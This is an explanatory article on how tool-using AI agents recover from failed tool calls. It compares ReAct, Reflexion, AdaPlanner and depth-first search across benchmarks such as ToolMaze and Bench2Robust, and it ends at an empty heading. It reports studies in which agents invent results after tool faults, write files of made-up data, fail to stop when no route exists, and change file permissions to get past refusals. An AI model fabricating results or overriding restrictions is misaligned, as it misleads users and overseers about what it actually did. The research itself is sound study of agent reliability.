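# Recovering from Failed Tool Calls: ReAct, Reflexion, AdaPlanner and Depth-First Search Compared

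## Tool calls, how they fail, and a worked task

A tool-using agent is a language model that repeatedly calls an outside program, reads the result, and decides what to do next. These programs, called tools, let the agent do things it can't do with text alone, such as look up tonight's hotel prices or send an email. Many tools are web APIs, which are services that other companies run and software reaches over the internet. These services time out, shut down and sometimes return wrong data, so an agent needs a way to continue its task when a call fails. Researchers proposed four methods for this in 2022 and 2023: ReAct, Reflexion, AdaPlanner, and a form of depth-first search called DFSDT. In *Tool-Planner*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) later tested all four and a method of their own on the same tasks.

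### What a tool call contains

An agent needs a description of a tool before it can call it. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to tools, has a typical format. According to the protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool's definition includes a unique name, a plain-language description, and a schema that lists the tool's parameters, their types, and which are required. A tool call gives the tool's name and values for those parameters. The result has content, usually text, and a flag that marks an error.

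Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle tool calls* gives an example in which the model requests a tool named get_weather, with "San Francisco, CA" as the location and "celsius" as the unit. The program around the model runs the tool, adds the result ("15 degrees") to the conversation, and calls the model again. The model then writes either an answer or another tool call. The agent therefore alternates between model calls, which are requests to the language model, and tool calls, which are requests to outside programs. Each model call takes time and costs money, in addition to whatever the tool call requires. The agent's trajectory is the full sequence of thoughts, tool calls and results in one attempt at a task.

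If the weather service is down, the program returns a line of text that reports the fault, with the error flag on, and the model reads it like any other text. Some errors never reach the model. The Model Context Protocol separates execution errors, such as a failed API or a date in the past, from protocol errors, such as a call to an unknown tool. Programs should show the model execution errors and may show it protocol errors, but Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for programmers, describes a protocol error as one that the model never sees. An agent that invents a tool name may therefore get no message to learn from. Wrong parameters posed a similar problem until the standard adopted Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal to put such errors where the model can read them and correct the call.

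### Why calls fail

A tool call can fail because of a mistake by the agent or a problem with the tool. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a test of how well models criticise their own tool calls, lists four agent errors: choosing an unsuitable tool, calling a tool that does not exist, using a wrong parameter name and using a wrong parameter value. It classes problems such as timeouts and missing permissions as environment errors.

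Wrong parameters were the most common error when Liu and colleagues sorted the failures of their own system. An agent may leave out a value that the task needs, or write one in a format that the tool cannot process. It may also fill in extra parameters that the user never mentioned, as *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) points out. Sometimes the user's request leaves out a needed value. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of published failure studies, cites evidence that models then tend to make up a plausible value instead of asking for the real one. This is arguably worse than leaving the value out, since the tool will accept the made-up value and return no error.

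The best recent models rarely omit a required parameter, though the improvement is uneven. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), which tests agents on puzzles at four difficulty levels, counted 8.7 such omissions per puzzle for GPT-5 at the second level, compared with 0.7 for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Opus 4.6. At the hardest level, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.3 and MiniMax-M2 averaged 13.4.

Invented tool names came second in Liu and colleagues' count, and they are often close to the real name. In *CostBench* (2025), a benchmark for planning at the lowest cost, a model might call "Attraction_Finish" when the tool is called "Attraction_Finish_from_Step1_3Steps". More often, though, the agents in that benchmark called a real tool before an earlier step had produced the input it needed.

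On the tool's side, a service may be unavailable because it has timed out, its server has crashed, or its owner has withdrawn it. A rate limit is a milder case, in which the service works but temporarily refuses requests because it has received too many. Web services mark these conditions with numbered status codes, such as 404 for not found and 429 for too many requests.

The remaining cause is wrong data. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop's stock count that comes back negative because the inventory system is late with its updates. Kraishan (*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, 2026) produced such faults on purpose by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field. They also occur naturally. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) ran an automatic detector over 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools, and it flagged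 0.80% of them, including error messages inside responses marked as successful. The 0.80% can't be read as a failure rate, because nobody checked every flag and, in a separate test, the detector caught only 6 of 27 corruptions inside plausible text.

Wrong data can also come from outside the service. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the tool collection ToolUniverse, examines the whole tool-call chain, including the wrapper, the code that connects the agent to the API.

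### Four cases

Two properties of a failure matter more for recovery than its cause. The first is whether the agent can see it. An explicit fault produces a status code or an error message, while a silent fault produces a result that is well formed but wrong. *Tools Fail* (2024), an early study of silent faults, challenged the common assumption that errors come with a signal. Following that study, *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, counts a fault as silent if the output fits the tool's schema and raises no exception but is wrong. Some papers, including Zhu and colleagues', call these faults "implicit".

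The other property is how long the fault lasts. Retrying can clear a transient fault but not a permanent one. Zhu and colleagues combined the two properties into four cases and built their benchmark, ToolMaze, around them.

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Too many requests (429); gateway timeout (504) | Tool not found (404); tool permanently removed (410) |
| Silent | A price is out of date on one call and correct on the next | A currency converter returns the same wrong rate on every call |

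The agents in ToolMaze recovered far less often from silent faults than from explicit ones. An agent also cannot observe whether a fault is transient or permanent. It has to try again or guess from the error message, which can be misleading. For example, ToolMaze lists status code 503, "service unavailable", as transient, and specification.website's guide *Maintenance pages* likewise describes it as the signal for a temporary outage. But a service that its owner has abandoned can keep returning 503 indefinitely.

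### ToolBench

Most comparisons of the four strategies use the same collection of tools and tasks, ToolBench, introduced in *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built it from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for APIs. They started with 53,190 APIs, tested whether each one worked, then called it for an example response. They kept 16,464 after removing those that were consistently slow or returned error messages or raw web-page code. In ToolBench, a "tool" is a bundle of related APIs (the 16,464 belong to 3,451 tools), so each tool call is a request to one API.

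The tasks come in three sets:

- I1 has tasks that need a single tool, though usually several of its APIs.
- I2 has tasks for several tools from the same RapidAPI category. There are 49 categories, such as sports, finance and weather.
- I3 has tasks for several tools from the same RapidAPI collection, a finer grouping by shared function or purpose that can cut across categories.

Liu and colleagues call the same sets G1, G2 and G3. The test portion has 1,100 tasks, only 100 of them from I3, so one task changes an I3 score by one percentage point.

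Qin and colleagues sampled some APIs and then had ChatGPT write a task that would use them. This method guarantees variety in the tasks but makes them somewhat less realistic. In one example from their prompt, a user wants to name a kitten after Kobe Bryant and throw it a party, and so needs basketball news, cat facts and a hotel in Houston. In the main tests, each agent also received the relevant APIs for its task and did not have to search for them among the 16,464.

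Pass rate is the share of tasks an agent passes within a limited budget, as judged by a language model. The judging rules can also credit an agent for giving up. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks a method's solution over that of a fixed baseline, usually ChatGPT with ReAct.

ToolBench depended on live APIs, and many of them stopped working. When Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) rescanned the APIs for *StableToolBench*, only 44.4% of calls succeeded. Most of the others failed because the service was no longer available, and some because they lacked authorisation. The four methods that Guo and colleagues re-ran all scored lower than Qin and colleagues had reported, and performance fell much further when they deliberately disabled up to half of the working tools. Their replacement benchmark returns a stored response if it has one, otherwise calls the real API, and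 uses a language model to simulate the response if that fails. Researchers still use it, including in *ParaTool* (2026), which proposes a new way of teaching tools to models.

This history limits what the older scores can show about recovery. Agents tested on the original ToolBench encountered whatever tools happened to be broken at the time, with no faults added deliberately. Their pass rates therefore combine recovery from broken tools with ordinary skill at planning and filling in parameters.

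### A worked task

A small task with known faults makes the strategies easier to compare. A user asks an agent to find a hotel in Tokyo, look up its nightly price, convert it to euros, and email the result to a colleague. The search and price tools work, and the price is 24,000 yen. The agent has three currency conversion tools that accept the same parameters, and their descriptions give no reason to prefer one.

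- Converter A is permanently down and returns a 503 error on every call.
- Converter B works. At 160 yen to the euro (a made-up rate, for easy arithmetic) it returns 150 euros.
- Converter C returns a plausible but wrong rate, 128 yen to the euro, and so a price of 187.50 euros. It makes the same mistake every time and reports no error.

Of the four cases, A's fault is the explicit, permanent one, although its status code suggests a transient fault. B is a substitute tool, meaning a different tool that can do the failed tool's job in the task. C looks like a substitute too, but it has a silent, permanent fault. Its answer of 187.50 euros is an ordinary price for a hotel room, so the agent would need B's answer or some knowledge of the exchange rate to notice anything wrong.

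The last step differs from the others because the agent cannot undo an email. Zhu and colleagues class tools such as send_email and book_flight as actions, meaning operations with effects outside the agent, and usually place them at the end of a task. A wrong conversion does no harm if a second call replaces it before the agent sends the email, but otherwise the colleague receives the wrong price.

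If converter A had worked, the job would have taken four tool calls. An agent that tries A first and then goes straight to B needs five. The agent succeeds if it sends exactly one email, with the figure of 150 euros. It can fail by retrying A until its budget runs out, by sending C's figure, or by sending two emails.

The four strategies differ in what the agent does after A's error:

- With ReAct the agent stays in one line of action, alternating a written thought with a tool call, and picks its next call from where it stands.
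- With Reflexion the attempt runs to its end and fails, and the agent writes itself a lesson about what went wrong and starts the task again with that lesson in view.
- With AdaPlanner the agent has written a plan for the whole task in advance, and it revises that plan when a result does not fit.
- With DFSDT the agent abandons the failed step, returns to an earlier point in the trajectory (backtracking), and tries a different call from there, knowing which ones it has already tried.

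Liu and colleagues adapted Reflexion for their comparison. After an error, their version used the error message to look for a next step instead of restarting the task, so their Reflexion scores are weak evidence about restarting. As the worked task shows, restarting and backtracking both return the agent to an earlier point, but neither can unsend an email.

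## Telling a failed call from a good one, and choosing to retry, switch or stop

An agent should retry a failed tool call if the fault is temporary and switch to another tool if the fault is permanent. If it has no way left to reach the goal, it should stop and tell the user what it could not do.

Some failures are the agent's own fault and need a corrected call. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, therefore sort errors by the action they require. A dropped connection calls for the same call again, an error that names a bad value calls for a new value, and a refused permission calls for a report to the user. Other errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response. (The wording and placement of an error message also affect what a model does next.)

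A retry limit is useful because the agent can't tell how long a fault will last. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) give a supervising model a short guide with such limits. After a timeout or a 503 error, the agent may retry once or twice before switching to an alternative or reporting the failure. If the data is garbled or incomplete, the agent may retry once before treating the data as unavailable. It should not retry when permission is refused.

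### When a retry is unsafe

A timeout shows only that no reply arrived in time. The server may have carried out the request before the network lost the reply. Repeating a currency conversion does no harm, but repeating a call that sends an email may send it twice.

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, propose that the program around the model should check before it retries. After an unclear response, the program waits and then looks for the intended effect, for example by reading the list of sent messages. This check has three possible outcomes:

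- If the effect is there, the program reports success.
- If the evidence is inconclusive, it waits and checks again, because some systems take time to show an update.
- If the effect is definitely absent, it sends the request again.

Each request also carries an idempotency key, a label that lets the server detect and ignore repeats. In simulated tasks, this procedure substantially reduced duplicate actions and left task success about the same. However, the procedure requires someone to define what counts as done for each action. For instance, a check that only confirms a record exists would pass a record with half its fields empty.

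### Noticing the fault

With any of the four strategies, an agent can choose a response only if it knows that something went wrong. If the agent accepts converter C's 187.50 euros, it has no reason to rethink its next step, write a lesson, revise its plan or backtrack, and it emails the wrong price.

Kraishan tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, with at most one fault per trial, and measured whether agents noticed a fault separately from whether they recovered from it. A language model read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error but only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also treated the result as a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so some of the 58.8% may be unrelated to the fault. The rate barely varied by type of explicit error, staying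 between 91.2% and 91.6% for timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters.

A general instruction to check each result did not help the agent notice wrong values. When Kraishan added one to the prompt, the share of wrong values the agent noticed went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The test covered only Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without extended reasoning.

Noticing a fault doesn't guarantee recovery either. Kraishan found that, among trials with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed the fault. But the link weakened and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the model used.

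*Outcome Monitors* is better evidence on this point because it used automatic checks, rather than the agent, to detect violations such as a negative price. When a check found one, the agent received a warning and a list of other tools it could use. On 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks, all with silent faults, this raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. In a separate test, a warning without the list gave no gain, and restoring the list added 11.4 percentage points. Agents evidently needed to know both that a result was bad and which other tools they could use.

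### ToolMaze

ToolMaze, which Zhu and colleagues released in June 2026, tests both noticing a failed call and choosing what to do next. Its 270 simulated tools are modelled on real APIs: 78 fetch information, 69 process it, and 123 carry out actions. The 400 base tasks are split equally among four levels, which differ in the alternatives they offer.

| Level | Structure | Average tool calls without a fault | Response to a permanent fault |
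|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | One chain of tools, no alternatives | 5.30 | Stop and report the failure |
| C2 | A step with a simple substitute | 5.75 | Replace that step |
| C3 | A sequence of tools that a different sequence can replace | 6.66 | Change to the other sequence |
| C4 | Several such choices in a longer task | 11.00 | Find a way round on the affected branch |

Each task comes in five versions, for a total of 2,000 test cases. One version has no fault, and each of the other four has a fault that is either explicit or silent and either transient or permanent. If several tools can do the same step, the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first, so the agent can't avoid it by a lucky first choice. The other tools keep working. Transient faults affect only the first call.

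A language model wrote the silent faults, under instructions to make them detectable by common sense without outside information. They are more obvious than many real silent faults, and include negative prices, confirmed bookings with no booking number, and Tokyo's weather in answer to a question about Beijing.

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a limit of 25 steps per task. They used two prompts. The standard prompt has no mention of tool failures. In the other, they told the agent that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and that a different combination of tools may work. They also asked it to judge whether each result is usable and, if a step is impossible, to stop and report that step.

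#### Recovery rate and recovery cost

The recovery rate is the share of runs with a valid response to the fault, counting only runs in which the agent encountered it. A valid response is a retry that clears a transient fault, a switch to another route, or a stop when no route exists. The agent can recover and still fail the task later for another reason.

Recovery cost measures wasted tool calls. For a run in which the agent encountered the fault, it is

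recovery cost = 1 − s × m / max(n, m)

where n is the number of tool calls from the faulty response to the end, m is the smallest number that could have finished the task from there, and s is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. A perfect recovery costs 0 and a failed task costs 1. Suppose the hotel agent gets converter A's error, tries A twice more, then calls B and sends the email. It has made four calls where two would have been enough, so the cost is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5.

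Zhu and colleagues average this cost over all runs and count a run that never reached the fault as zero. An agent that breaks down early can therefore have a low average cost, so the average is hard to interpret without the recovery rate.

#### Results by type of fault

With the warning in the prompt, mean recovery rates across the nine models were as follows. Each silent rate is the explicit rate minus the reported gap.

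| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.44% | 38.12% |
| Silent | 27.69% | 17.58% |

Explicit transient faults are easy to recover from because the agent sees an error and the obvious response, retrying, works. When the fault is permanent, the agent has to give up on the tool and either find another route or recognise that there is none. Recovery was on average 37.15 points lower for silent faults than for explicit ones, with a gap of 53.75 points for transient faults and 20.54 for permanent ones. The gap is smaller for permanent faults mainly because agents already recovered poorly from the explicit ones.

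The warning helped some models far more than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recovery rate on silent transient faults rose from 8.09% to 54.98%. The rate for Qwen3.5-35B, a much smaller open-weight model, rose only from 10.87% to 12.71%. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding that a request to check results had no effect, but the two studies tested different models, and ToolMaze uses wrong values that are meant to be obvious and a prompt that also explains what to do about them.

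#### Why a simple substitute made tasks easiest

Agents did best at level C2, even though C1 tasks are slightly shorter. They did worse at C1 because it has no second route, so the only valid response to a permanent fault is to stop, and agents often carried on with the later steps. At C2, the agent can replace one tool and continue as before. C3 requires it to replace a whole sequence, and C4 adds more branches and nearly doubles the length of the task.

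DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results with the warning fit this explanation. It recovered from explicit permanent faults in 44.79% of C1 runs, 72.63% of C2 runs, 41.00% of C3 runs and 33.20% of C4 runs. When the explicit fault was transient, a retry was enough and a substitute gave no advantage. The model recovered from these faults in 96.84% of C1 runs and 88.30% of C2 runs.

#### Why larger models recovered only slightly better

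Zhu and colleagues fitted a line to the results of the six open-weight models and found that each tenfold increase in parameters went with 17.85 more points of task success without faults, but only 4.88 more points of recovery. They conclude that replanning after a fault is a separate ability that may need its own training. This is plausible, since a model can become very good at completing tasks with working tools without ever having to check whether a result is wrong.

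Six models from several developers are weak evidence for a rate of growth, though, because they differ in training as well as size. With the warning, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-397B each completed 44.5% of the tasks without faults and averaged a 35.3% recovery rate. Qwen3.5-397B has almost fifteen times as many parameters but belongs to an earlier version of the series. The two slopes do differ in this sample, but the difference can't be attributed to size alone.

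### Agents that invent an answer

If an agent can't recover, the user is much better off with an honest report than with a made-up result. Kaynar and colleagues measured how often agents give each, using real files, databases and shell commands, plus a local web server. They wrote 30 tasks with known answers, each with an alternative route, and introduced nine types of fault. Four ReAct-style agents completed 2,100 runs with faults. A separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known one and graded it as correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact) or an honest failure.

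| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

Correct recovery ranged from 19% to 68%, and confident fabrication from 6% to 26%. The Llama models' age doesn't fully explain these differences, since Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often.

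In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Cut-off results like this led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, more than any other fault. Refused file permissions led to fabrication in 15.3% of runs and to an honest failure in 78.1%.

Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the returned content was responsible for the fabrication by changing only that content and keeping the tool and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data and in 16.0% after an explicit refusal. Across the main runs, however, fault type accounts for only about 6% of the variation in fabrication, and the choice of model for about 4%.

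With permanent faults, agents invented answers less often when they retried more, even though retrying used up their steps. Those that retried a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it once or not at all. When the data was incomplete or garbled, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts the bad data as soon as it arrives and bases its answer on it.

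#### Checking answers against tool output

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, which combined a stronger model with checks written in ordinary code. The code searched the tool outputs for the answer's main figures and recalculated simple totals. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once. Correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. These gains can't be attributed to the checks alone, because the monitor also advised agents during the run. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less with the monitor but also gave fewer correct answers.

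The monitor helped least with cut-off results, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. If an agent receives only half the rows and sums them, its total matches the rows it received, so comparing the total with the tool output reveals no problem. The monitor also began its step-by-step review only after an error appeared, and a cut-off result produces no error.

An instruction never to fabricate had the same weakness. It lowered fabrication overall, to 13.7%, but not for cut-off results. Removing the agents' written reasoning raised fabrication to 25.6%. This is hard to reconcile with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their ordinary counterparts. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, since Kraishan counted a fault as noticed only if the agent mentioned it.

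Agents can sometimes do better than honestly reporting failure. They produced a correct answer in only 6.6% of runs with a refused permission, even though each task had an alternative route. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Outside a test, an agent should hesitate to change permissions, because someone may have restricted the file on purpose.

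### Bench2Robust

In many tests with random faults, luck can hide a bad decision. An agent that retries everything looks skilled if the fault happens to clear, and an agent that retries sensibly looks poor if it does not. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, address this by fixing in advance what each task requires. They use three scenarios:

- The original route stays open, so a retry can work.
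- One route is closed for the whole task, and the agent has to switch to an equivalent tool.
- Every route is closed, and the agent should stop and pass the problem to a person.

Random faults also occur on the open routes. Each call there has a 60% chance of a clean result, with at most five random faults per task and at most two in a row on the same tool. Chen and colleagues ran seven models on ten sets of customer-service and function-calling tasks, using the tools supplied with each set. Performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points. The exception was a small gain, within the noise, on a set of only 50 tasks.

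A 40% fault rate is deliberately severe, but lower rates also hurt performance. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, passed 64.3% of the retail tasks without faults, 53.2% when 5% of calls were faulty, and about 20% when 40% were. It also took fewer steps per task at the 40% rate than without faults, which suggests that it often gave up early.

Chen and colleagues added recovery information to the prompt, including equivalent tools, rules for retrying, and estimates of how often tasks had recovered after each error. They also trained the model on tasks with faults. Under severe faults, the added information alone raised the pass rate from 20.1% to 36.9%, training alone raised it to 26.4%, and the two together raised it to 40.8%. Most of the benefit of the information came from the tool list and the rules. In a test with fixed estimates, the list and rules added 10.5 points and the estimates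 alone added 1.7.

The information did not help when tools returned plausible but wrong values. The pass rate on tasks with these faults fell from 33.8% to 29.2%. Advice about what to do after an error is of little use if the agent doesn't notice the error.

Bench2Robust doesn't test whether an agent stops when it should or avoids unsafe retries. The scenario with no open route appears only in training, because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly. A call that returns an explicit error never takes effect in the simulation, so retrying it can't duplicate an order or a payment.

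ToolMaze's C1 tasks score whether an agent stops when it should, and the results are poor. After an explicit permanent fault, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded correctly in 25.81% of runs with the warning and 13.83% without it. Woo and colleagues saw the same weakness in a coding agent whose data service refused access. Running on Qwen3-32B, the agent reported the problem in three of six tasks and wrote a file of invented results in the other three, though six tasks are too few to give a reliable rate.

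### Converters A and C

A conversion has no side effects, so the agent can safely retry converter A after its 503 error, but it must decide how many times. Suppose that half of all 503 errors are transient and that a retry succeeds half the time when the error is transient. The first retry then has a one-in-four chance of success. If it fails, the probability that the error is permanent rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and if a second retry also fails, it rises to 4/5.

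These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why retries quickly lose their value. A switch takes one tool call, the same as a retry, so it is reasonable to retry at most once when a substitute is available. With one retry, the job takes six tool calls. If A were the only converter, a few more retries with pauses between them would make sense before the agent stopped and reported that it could not convert the price.

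Switching is also risky because the agent has no reason to prefer B to C. If it picks at random and accepts the first answer, it has an even chance of emailing the wrong price. Retrying C would return 187.50 euros again. A comparison with tool output, like the one Kaynar and colleagues used, would accept that figure because C did return it. A check learned from C's past results would also accept it because C has always made the same mistake. C's error is less obvious than the silent faults in ToolMaze, so recovery may be less likely here than the 17.58% rate for silent permanent faults.

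The agent can find the problem by calling both converters, which takes one extra tool call. The results are 150 and 187.50 euros, so at least one converter is wrong, but the agent can't tell which from the results alone. If it knows that a euro buys roughly 160 yen, it can choose B's figure. Otherwise it should stop before sending the email and give the user both results.

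## Recovering within one line of action: ReAct

ReAct has no separate procedure for failure. The agent keeps alternating thoughts and tool calls, so after a failed call it reads the error and continues from where it is.

### Thoughts, actions and observations

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, combined two abilities that researchers had mostly studied separately: reasoning in writing and taking actions. At each step t, the agent chooses its next action from its context, which is everything that has happened so far:

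c_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, ..., a_{t−1}, o_t)

Each o is an observation, such as a tool's result, and each a is an action. An agent without ReAct picks its actions from a fixed set A, such as the available tool calls. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is everything the agent could write in ordinary language. An action from L, called a thought, changes nothing outside the agent and returns no observation, but it stays in the context and can influence later actions.

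Yao and colleagues did no training in their main experiments. They gave PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, one to six example trajectories, and the model continued in the same pattern. Thoughts helped most in long tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of games, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, adding thoughts raised the score only from 25.7% to 27.4%.

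In ReAct, a tool error is added to the context as an observation, just like a successful result, and recovery depends on what the model writes next. A helpful error message can make a good next step more likely. When the agent in the HotpotQA tests searched for a Wikipedia page that did not exist, the tool suggested five similar titles. Because the context only grows, the failed call and its error stay there for the rest of the attempt.

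### The hotel task with ReAct

In a good run, the agent switches to converter B as soon as A fails.

| Step | Thought | Tool call | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need a hotel in Tokyo. | Hotel search | One hotel |
| 2 | Next I need its nightly price. | Price lookup | 24,000 yen |
| 3 | The user wants this in euros. | Converter A | Error 503 |
| 4 | A is unavailable, and B accepts the same parameters. | Converter B | 150 euros |
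| 5 | I have everything for the email. | Send email | Sent |

But nothing in ReAct makes the agent write that fourth thought. It could have decided that A was probably busy and called A again. After a second error, the same thought still looks plausible and leads to a third call. If the program allows ten tool calls, an agent that continues like this uses the last eight on A and never sends the email.

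### Why agents repeat failed calls

Yao and colleagues saw this kind of loop when they sampled 50 of their HotpotQA trajectories with wrong answers and sorted them by hand. Reasoning errors, which include getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, made up 47%, but they gave no separate figure for loops. In another 23%, a search returned nothing useful and the agent had trouble finding a better query. In most of the remaining cases, the answer was right but did not match the expected wording. Allowing more than seven steps did not improve the results. Yao and colleagues suspected that the loops came from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word.

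These figures describe a 2022 model searching for facts with a working tool, so they are weak evidence about how current agents handle broken tools. Some recent models still repeat calls. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, counted the tasks in which an agent repeated a call with identical parameters. Working one step at a time, Gemini 3 Flash did so in 29.3% of tasks on one set of database questions and 45.5% on a harder version of HotpotQA. The HotpotQA figure rose to 66.9% when the search tool returned only its top document, and so failed more often. It was 13.9% when the model planned all its calls in advance and revised the plan only after a failure.

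Other models repeated calls much less. At the default settings, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B did not exceed 2.2% on any of the five task sets. GPT-5-mini reached 39.5% on the harder HotpotQA but stayed below 4% elsewhere. A single repeated call is not necessarily a loop, so these rates overstate how often agents got stuck.

One possible cause is that the failed call's own text makes the model more likely to write it again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this on six small models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, using a measure called corrective gain:

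G = log P(failed call | context before the attempt) − log P(failed call | context with the call and its error)

G is positive if the error leads the model to avoid the failed call, but it was negative for all six models. In simulated office tasks, Gumaan compared the probabilities of four candidate calls for the next step. The failed call's average probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error with an acknowledgement that gave no sign of success or failure. The presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the effect, so these models were mostly copying the earlier call.

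The remedies that worked removed that text. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure eliminated 76% of the effect, while an instruction not to repeat failed calls did not help. Deleting the whole attempt was worse than leaving it in. Exact repeats became 2.6 times as common, presumably because the model then faces the same context that led to the failed call.

Copying is a less convincing explanation for larger models. Woo and colleagues calculated the same measure for most of their 13 models, which have 3 to 70 billion parameters, and found that it was positive on average. The error usually made a repeat less likely, but in about 12% of cases it made one more likely.

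A program can also detect repetition while the agent works. The method in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) adds a notice to the context if the agent makes identical calls in three consecutive steps, or if it gets the same error again after failing to respond to it effectively. The notice for repeated calls tells the agent to examine the previous result and change the call only if new evidence justifies it.

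### Whether the written thoughts matter

ReAct's gains may come more from the examples in its prompt than from the reasoning it encourages. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested this by returning to ALFWorld and varying only the examples. The table shows the percentage of games each model completed.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
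|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts with no information about the task | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Failed actions instead of guiding thoughts | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Both examples from another type of chore | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

All three GPT models did better when the thoughts came at the start, so their success did not come from alternating thoughts with actions. The content of the thoughts made little difference to the GPT-3.5 models, but Claude 3 Opus's success rate fell by almost half when the thoughts were uninformative. However, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played only 60 games per version, so a gap of ten percentage points is six games.

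Using examples of a different chore had the largest effect, even though the chores share most of their actions. In a further test, GPT-3.5 Instruct was given examples of putting one object somewhere and then had to do the same with two. Its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating similar examples, not reasoning about the task.

The original ReAct examples for ALFWorld contain no failed actions, so they don't show the model what a failure looks like. Examples with failed actions did as well as the standard ones or better.

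This criticism applies only partly to current agents. Developers now train models to call tools, and an agent can often work from tool definitions alone, in which case its performance can't depend on how closely example trajectories match the task. The models may still do worse with tools unlike those in their training, but experiments that vary only the prompt can't test that. Kaynar and colleagues also found that newer agents fabricated more answers when they didn't write out their reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning does affect what they do.

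### Native tool calling and automatic retries

Modern tool calling keeps the ReAct loop but changes its format. An application that follows OpenAI's guide to function calling still alternates model calls and tool calls as long as the task requires. Each tool call arrives as structured data, so the program doesn't have to find it in the model's prose. A written thought is optional. In Anthropic's version, one response can contain several calls, each with an identifier that links it to its result. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* runs the loop for developers and handles errors.

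Agent frameworks, which are libraries for building agents, add their own code for failed calls. Woo and colleagues list four examples:

- LangChain can repeat a failed call without consulting the model. By default it retries twice, with a longer pause each time, and then shows the model the error. A separate feature turns a tool's crash into a message that the model can read.
- Google's *Reflect and Retry plugin for ADK* gives the model guidance on what went wrong and lets it try again. It counts failures separately for each tool and allows three retries by default.
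- OpenAI's Agents SDK turns a tool's crash into a message for the model, using a function that the developer can replace.
- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets developers add information to the context after a failed call.

The choice between LangChain's and Google's approaches matters when a fault is permanent. With LangChain's default settings, the program calls converter A three times before any error reaches the agent. This wastes two tool calls but no model calls. With Google's plugin, the first error reaches the model, which can switch to B immediately. If the model keeps calling A, the plugin raises an error once the retries run out, unless the developer has turned this off.

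Automatic retries are riskier for the email, because LangChain's default settings retry after almost any tool error, including a timeout. Developers can limit retries to chosen tools. They can also cap the total number of model or tool calls, which ends a loop even if the model never detects it.

In a survey in October 2026, Woo and colleagues found no controlled evaluation of any of these retry features.

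### How an error reaches the model

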